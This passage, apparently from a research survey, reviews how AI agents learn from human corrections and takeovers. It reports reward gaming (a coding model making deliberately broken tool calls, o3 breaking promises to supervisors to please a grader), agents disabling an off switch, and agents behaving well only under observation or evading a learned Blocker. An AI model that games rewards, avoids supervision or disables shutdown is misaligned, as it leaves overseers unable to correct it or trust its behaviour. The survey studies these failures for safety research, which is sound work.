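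A user might tell a customer support agent not to search the help articles for enterprise customers. The agent can't apply this rule until it has looked up the customer, so the lookup is the rule's trigger. During later tasks, the system searches its rules again after each tool call and adds those whose triggers match. It supplies formatting rules at the start, because a rule such as "write USD next to amounts" shares no words with most requests it applies to. If two users have given conflicting rules, the system follows each user's own rule when that user is asking. For anyone else, it follows the rule supported by more corrections, or neither if there is no majority.

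Vahdat and Vaezipoor tested the system in 71 scenarios about financial analysis and customer support. In most of them, they corrected an agent on one case and tested it on another. The agent followed 10 per cent of the weighted requirements without memory, 55 per cent when the system retrieved passages from old logs, and 95 per cent with triggered rules. The rules averaged 159 tokens (words or parts of words) per query, compared with 1,705 for the passages. Results were similar on five other models.

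The corrections came from Vahdat and Vaezipoor, who also built the test, the scoring guide and most of the systems compared. The system scored 95 per cent, but it would probably do worse with users who contradict themselves or complain vaguely. Part of the improvement came from rules that the system derived from failed tool calls, without human correction.

In *Decision Context*, attaching a one-sentence reason to each rule didn't improve compliance on any model tested, and sometimes lowered it slightly, because the agent would weigh the reason and override the rule. This appears to contradict *LiveAsset*, where removing the explanations lowered requirement satisfaction by 3 to 14 points. The difference may lie in what the explanations are for. LiveAsset's agent and checker use them to judge whether a requirement applies. In Decision Context, the trigger has already determined that, so a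 reason only gives the agent grounds to override the rule. Neither team tested this directly.

### Changing the model's weights

Both systems leave the language model unchanged. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that this is more practical than changing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which needs training equipment, can erase older skills and requires a new safety evaluation each time. Its agents stored short lessons from feedback and retrieved them when relevant. On the stronger of two models, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent. But stored lessons take up space in the agent's input on every later task, and the agent may ignore them.

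Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, change the weights using only the user's next message. Language models can often fix a reply once they have read the complaint about it. The method therefore compares how probable each token of the original reply is with and without the complaint in view. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ the $i$th token of the reply, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it and $o$ the user's next message, the training signal for that token is

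$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence beginning with "YES", and complains. Suppose the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.03. The training signals are the changes in log probability, about +0.25 and −3.0, so training keeps the answer and discourages the rest of the sentence. Expert Intervention Learning requires a guess about how many steps before a takeover were bad, whereas this method produces a separate estimate for every token. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the model interprets the complaint.

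The training data came from 14,000 real conversations between people and GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, chosen because they contained feedback. Training improved an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on all five benchmarks reported. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, an automated comparison of answers, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. Three other models also improved on those two tests, although one got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When Qwen3-8B was trained on a random sample of conversations instead, it improved less and its mathematics and coding scores fell. The gains are mostly small, but they show that ordinary users' unlabelled replies contain usable corrections. The method can't distinguish a fair complaint from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

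*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that keep learning while people use them. A second model reads each user reply or tool result and scores the agent's previous action as good, bad or unclear. If the reply says what the agent should have done, such as checking a file first, the second model also writes a hint. Training combines the score with a token-by-token comparison like the one above that uses the hint in place of the raw reply.

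The users, again simulated, were a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a simple preference such as no bold text or numbered lists. The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first reply satisfied a user three sessions in a row.

| Method | One agent learning from all three users | A separate agent for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
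| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was faster than storing memories only when users shared an agent. When one person had a private agent, storing memories worked just as well, and memories are easier to undo than weight changes.

Sharing raises the problem of how widely a correction should apply. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts and check whether each part is something every fully acceptable answer to the original request would have to satisfy. Parts that meet this test, such as factual corrections, change the model's default behaviour. If only some acceptable answers would satisfy a part, such as a request for a kitchen analogy, a second component learns when to add it. Neither the default behaviour nor the second component is updated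 from unrelated requests.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, trained its coding model while paying customers used it for everyday work. The company turned users' responses into rewards and released a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13 per cent. The company gives no margins of error and doesn't separate corrections from other responses. The model also learned to exploit the reward. For example, it made deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the system discarded those examples. The team caught this and changed the scoring.

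### Polite users

Mild reactions cause trouble for any method that learns from what people say. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do shopping and customer service tasks each day and retrained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have gone well. Kongsilp simulated 127 of these careers, lasting from 14 days to a year. Programs played the users, and some politely thanked the agent when it had failed.

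One version used a separate model to judge success from the user's reaction. That model counted it as approval when users politely gave up, and three of the version's five agents collapsed after one night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five agents stayed close to agents trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of agents that judged themselves, because their lessons were accurate but too few.

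A user's reaction can mislead an agent, even when it is read correctly, if the user doesn't know what happened. In the customer service tasks, the customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their records. The separate model read their thanks correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it chose for training were failures. Across 97 of the two-week shopping careers, agents that trained on a larger share of failures tended to perform worse by the end (a correlation of −0.81).

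### Locating the fault inside the model

Researchers can also use an intervention to decide where to look inside a model. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user says to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which one even though there is only one such draft. A fixed rule with access to the right answer stood in for the supervisor and marked every needless question. An independent person judged 60 of the episodes and agreed closely with the rule.

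Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as the model processes a request. Zavattari and colleagues used the marked episodes to find the direction in those numbers that best separated runs about to ask a question from runs about to act. They then changed the numbers only along that direction, at the moment of decision. In five families of models, this turned 72 to 100 per cent of needless questions in new episodes into actions, but the change had to go beyond the typical value for acting. When the change stopped at that value, four families switched to acting in only 12 to 20 per cent of cases. Changes along random directions at the same locations had no effect on any of the cases.

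A second direction separated clear requests from ambiguous ones. In four of the families, it marked the request as clear even when the agent went on to ask. Changing it in two of them had almost no effect on the decision. These agents had the information that the request was clear, but their decision didn't depend on it. Teaching them to recognise clear requests therefore wouldn't fix the fault, although the supervisor's correction might suggest that they couldn't recognise one.

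Zavattari and colleagues tried two remedies. The first nudged the agent towards acting, but only when it was about to ask a question about a request that looked clear. On one model, this cut failures from about 91 to 19 per 200 episodes and removed only a few legitimate questions. The second remedy, an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions, made the same model need more interventions.

The second remedy retrained the model's weights on the corrections, either in only the layers around the decision or in all layers by behaviour cloning. A run passed if it at least halved both interventions and the overall amount of supervision needed, and if the agent still asked nearly all its legitimate questions and kept its other abilities.

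| Model | Needless questions changed by the strong push | Runs passed, nearby layers only | Runs passed, cloning in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Knowing where the decision happens didn't usually lead to a better repair. The narrow edit taught gemma never to ask, even when it should. Cloning worked better for four of the five models, and both rules written in advance to predict which repair would work better failed. The models are small, the tasks are single lines, and only 5 of 13 families made the mistake in a way that could be studied with the method.

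The first apparent model fault the team found was caused by a bug in the surrounding software. In about half of episodes, agents asked a question, got an answer and asked again because the software hadn't shown them their earlier question. Once it did, the fault disappeared in both models tested. Retraining on the supervisor's corrections would have taken more resources and hidden the bug.

### Whether the interrupted agent would have failed

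Many methods for learning from interventions assume that things would have gone badly if nobody had stepped in. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, provide a way to test this assumption for software agents. With the help of two language models, they marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents working alone in desktop applications and on websites. Three researchers checked every label.

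The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help, 54.8 per cent of those in the desktop tasks and 32.8 per cent of those in the web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps in the desktop tasks and three in the web tasks, though a few recoveries took dozens. Among the desktop agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6 per cent of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9 per cent. A person who stopped a desktop agent at every error would therefore have interrupted it more than half the time when it could have recovered by itself.

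A preference pair that ranks the correction above the agent's first wrong step can be right even if the agent would have recovered, because that step was still a mistake. The label becomes doubtful when it covers all the later steps the agent never took, or when training treats the interruption as a failed task. Even agents that recovered from all their errors completed only 60 per cent of their tasks, compared with 18 per cent when they recovered from some and 21 per cent when they recovered from none.

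Waiting a few steps before intervening would avoid many needless interruptions, but it could be harmful if the next step deletes a file or sends a payment. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict from an agent's five most recent steps whether it would recover from an error. The predictions were right about three quarters of the time, but the program missed 25 to 41 per cent of the errors that the agents didn't recover from. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes a program that reviews a coding agent's actions before they run. It aims to intervene only when that should lead to a better final result than letting the agent continue, and it can learn from records of how past runs ended.

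None of this shows how often real interruptions are unnecessary. Duan and colleagues' recordings contain no interruptions, and people may step in mainly when agents make errors they can't fix. For a coding agent, researchers could find out by copying its files when someone stops it and letting the agent continue in the copy.

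## Whether the agent learns to act well or to avoid being corrected

People sometimes stop an agent that would have recovered without help. If training penalises every stop, the agent can earn more reward by being stopped less often, even if it acts no better. This is the main objection to using takeovers as a reward, and it has three premises:

1. Training penalises takeovers, as Luo and colleagues do in RLIF with a reward of −1.
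2. Takeovers become rarer if the agent acts well, but also if the supervisor has less occasion to step in, for instance because they can't see what the agent is doing.
3. The reward depends only on whether a takeover happened, so it is the same in both cases.

If the premises hold, this reward alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But the agent won't necessarily learn to avoid its supervisor, because what it learns also depends on what it can observe and which behaviour it finds first by trial and error.

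Suppose the delivery robot works in an office building where its supervisor has cameras in only half the corridors. One version of the robot drives well everywhere, while another drives well in the watched corridors but clips door frames in the rest. Nobody takes over from either, so both have a total reward of zero, the highest possible. The second version may not be trying to hide anything, since clipping door frames in unwatched corridors never lowered its reward and so training never discouraged it. An algorithm that treats a lack of intervention as approval would even label that driving as good.

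Needless takeovers strengthen the incentive to avoid supervision. If the supervisor takes over for no good reason on 2 per cent of trips through watched corridors, even a robot that drives perfectly loses an average of 0.02 reward per trip there, and nothing elsewhere. A robot that can choose its route then earns the most reward by keeping to the unwatched corridors, however well it drives.

If the robot can't tell the watched corridors from the unwatched ones, it can't drive differently in them, so the good driving it learns while watched should carry over. Most of the robots described so far were in roughly this position, since somebody watched the whole run. But a robot can learn to avoid correction even when it is always watched. Pronovost and colleagues' lander learned to stay away from the ground, where its supervisor might have stopped it. The objection doesn't apply to methods that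 only copy corrections, such as HG-DAgger, because they don't penalise takeovers.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

One reply is to use a learning rule that interruptions don't affect. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), worked out when this is possible. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. Going outside then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out. A safely interruptible agent is one that still learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

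Whether an agent has this property can depend on one detail of the temporal-difference update. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in which next action they use to estimate future rewards. Q-learning uses the best one, while Sarsa uses the one that was carried out:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

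Sarsa's update uses the next action, $a_{t+1}$, which isn't the agent's own choice during an interruption. Its values therefore include the effects of interruptions, while Q-learning's don't. In one example with a discount of 0.5, a course of action that earns 1 per step is worth 2, and an alternative that earns 0.9 per step is worth 1.8. If interruptions affect the better course at least half the time, its value under Sarsa falls below 1.75. Sarsa then learns to prefer the alternative, but Q-learning keeps to the better course. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from the agent's own policy.

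Their proof requires that the environment is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every state. Interruptions that always worked could prevent this exploration, so some have to fail. Under one schedule that the proof covers, a press of the stop button at step $t$ fails with probability $1/\ln t$. After a million steps, or 28 hours of driving for the delivery robot, about 7 per cent of presses would still do nothing. Designers can scale this probability down, but the robot then explores more slowly.

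Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on the objective it optimises. It need not be off-policy to ignore them, since the repaired version of Sarsa is on-policy and still does. Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward take interruptions into account. In a grid world with an off switch, Q-learning left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary search learned to disable it.

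In another of their tests, a supervisor checked each agent in simulation before letting it do the real task, and the reward had a flaw in both. In all 100 runs, the evolutionary search produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor stopped it. It earned less reward, but the supervisor could see its fault. But the algorithms that ignored interruptions also failed to avoid damage that would make their later actions unreliable.

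None of this answers the objection to RLIF. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written a correct reward for the task and that this reward doesn't depend on interruptions. In RLIF, the reward depends only on takeovers, so a Q-learning robot trained on it would learn to avoid them as it would anything else that lowers its reward. HIL-SERL, which rewards success and doesn't penalise takeovers, is closer to the setting Orseau and Armstrong assume, although a neural network trained for a few hours doesn't meet the conditions of their proof.

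### Corrections as information about the goal

A takeover could also be useful to an agent that aims to do what the person wants but isn't sure what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that doesn't know the value $U$ of its plan to a person. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

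A person who always judges correctly allows the plan only if $U$ isn't negative. Waiting for that person's decision is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never less than the value of acting immediately, $\mathbb{E}[U]$, or of switching off. Waiting is worth strictly more than either if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad. The robot loses nothing by leaving the switch alone, because the person uses it only on bad plans.

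Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot is considering a shortcut that is worth either 10 or −10 to its supervisor. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

| Robot's confidence that the shortcut is good | Go without asking | Wait, if the supervisor is always right | Wait, if the supervisor is wrong one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
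| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |

With equal stakes like these, waiting is better than going ahead only if the supervisor is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

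Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan of value $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the plan's true value. The second is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. A robot that is certain of the goal has no reason to defer to anyone who makes mistakes. This is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

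In the office building, this kind of uncertainty could reverse the robot's preference between corridors. A robot that is unsure how much room to leave around door frames would benefit from driving where its supervisor can see it, because it would learn from a takeover.

But the incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and its confidence may be misplaced. The robot with no feature for wet ground became more than 99 per cent sure that its supervisor cared about carts. If it applied the reasoning in the table, it would defer only to a supervisor who was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, and it would treat a correct takeover at a puddle as a mistake. But making the robot extremely uncertain would make it less useful. The person's decision is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might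 have a reason to disable the switch.

### Adding a reward for the task

A separate reward for finishing the task might seem to settle the matter, but it can make the problem worse. Suppose the delivery robot gets 10 for a delivery and −1 for the step before a takeover, as in Zhang and colleagues' GAINS. A careful trip takes 100 steps and a careless one takes 90. In a watched corridor, the supervisor takes over from a careless robot at step 50, and we can assume that this costs no time. With a discount of 0.99, the returns are as follows:

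| Driving | Corridor | Takeover penalty only | With the delivery reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Watched | 0 | 3.66 |
| Careless | Watched | −0.61 | 3.44 |
| Careful | Unwatched | 0 | 3.66 |
| Careless | Unwatched | 0 | 4.05 |

With only the takeover penalty, the robot gained nothing by driving carelessly in the unwatched corridors. Adding the delivery reward makes careless driving the better choice there, while careful driving stays better in the watched ones. A penalty of 1 for every knock detected by a bump sensor, in any corridor, could remove this difference. A task reward therefore helps if it measures what the supervisor cares about everywhere the robot drives. If it did this perfectly, takeovers would no longer need to supply any reward, though they could still prevent accidents and speed up learning.

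### When the agent can influence what it learns

The robot's choice of corridors also determines which corrections it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, but only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother, which in effect means choosing the goal instead of learning it.

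Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's choices can change, on average, which reward it ends up with. They call it uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. For example, suppose an agent learns its reward by asking one of two parents. If the parents are certain to agree, asking reveals a fact, and the choice of parent doesn't affect the reward.

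A process can be unriggable and still go wrong. In one example, a coin toss decides which side a chess program will play, and the program is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the program can choose to reverse the reward, but not the side it plays, so that it is rewarded for losing. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The program nevertheless gains by reversing the reward, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

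They also tested a grid-world version of the career example, in which the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". The agent learned not to ask, because its learning rule gave each career a probability of one half until it asked, which made going straight for the banker's money seem worth 4.9. Under the doctor goal, which both parents would have chosen, going for the money was worth −0.1, while pursuing the doctor career was worth 0.9.

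They propose basing the reward on what the parent would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent can't change that answer by avoiding the question, and in the experiment it learned to do what the parents wanted.

For the delivery robot, a similar rule would penalise whatever the supervisor would have objected to if they had been watching. Random checks could approximate this. Suppose the company records every corridor, and the supervisor reviews one trip in twenty, picked at random after it ends. The robot's route then can't affect its chance of a review, and if each objection counts twenty times, the average penalty is the same as if the supervisor had reviewed every trip. This works only for faults that show up in a recording, and such large, rare penalties would slow learning.

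Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process is almost certain to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. People can usually do this when an agent learns from takeovers.

### Learning to block what a person would block

Engineers can also automate the supervisor and keep it in place permanently. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) did this in an early test with three Atari games, described in *Trial without Error*. They defined one catastrophe in each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting one's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame, replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones and penalised the agent for attempting them. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over.

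Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with the Blocker caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

An earlier version of the *Road Runner* Blocker failed in a way that resembles the avoidance objection. It worked well at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to the unsupervised level. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and score more points, and by trial and error the agent had found a way of dying that the Blocker didn't detect. The agent lost reward whenever the Blocker intervened, so training favoured situations that the Blocker misclassified. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor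 of 20.

Penalising catastrophes without blocking them worked less well. The agents lost a lot of reward for each catastrophe but never stopped causing them. In *Pong*, this was because of forgetting. Even after one agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. RLIF should be less prone to forgetting because it keeps old takeovers in its training data, but an agent's good behaviour so far is still a weak reason to stop supervising it.

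The human labour was manageable only because the new agents attempted catastrophes so often. In *Pong*, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of such attempts, so the work took about four hours. An agent that already avoided catastrophes would attempt one only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples would then take 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a harder game, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

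### Evidence from a language model

More recent evidence shows that training can make a model favour whatever is rewarded by the grader, the program that scores its work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader acts just like one that follows the developers.

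To separate the two, the team trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The team then measured how often each copy broke a promise to a supervisor in order to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
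|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

What the model had read about the grader made far more difference late in training than earlier. The same trend appeared in neutral choices of coding style, averaged over 14 tests. When the documents instead set users against leadership, the model's tendency to side with either changed much less during training.

In this study, the grader scored finished work, and nobody interrupted the model or took over from it. The documents also told the model what the grader wanted, whereas a robot trained on takeovers would have to learn its supervisor's habits from experience. The results come from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The results make the avoidance objection more plausible, but they don't show that penalising takeovers leads a robot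 to avoid them. Researchers could test that more directly by supervising a robot in only half of its training corridors, letting it observe which half, and comparing how it drives in each.
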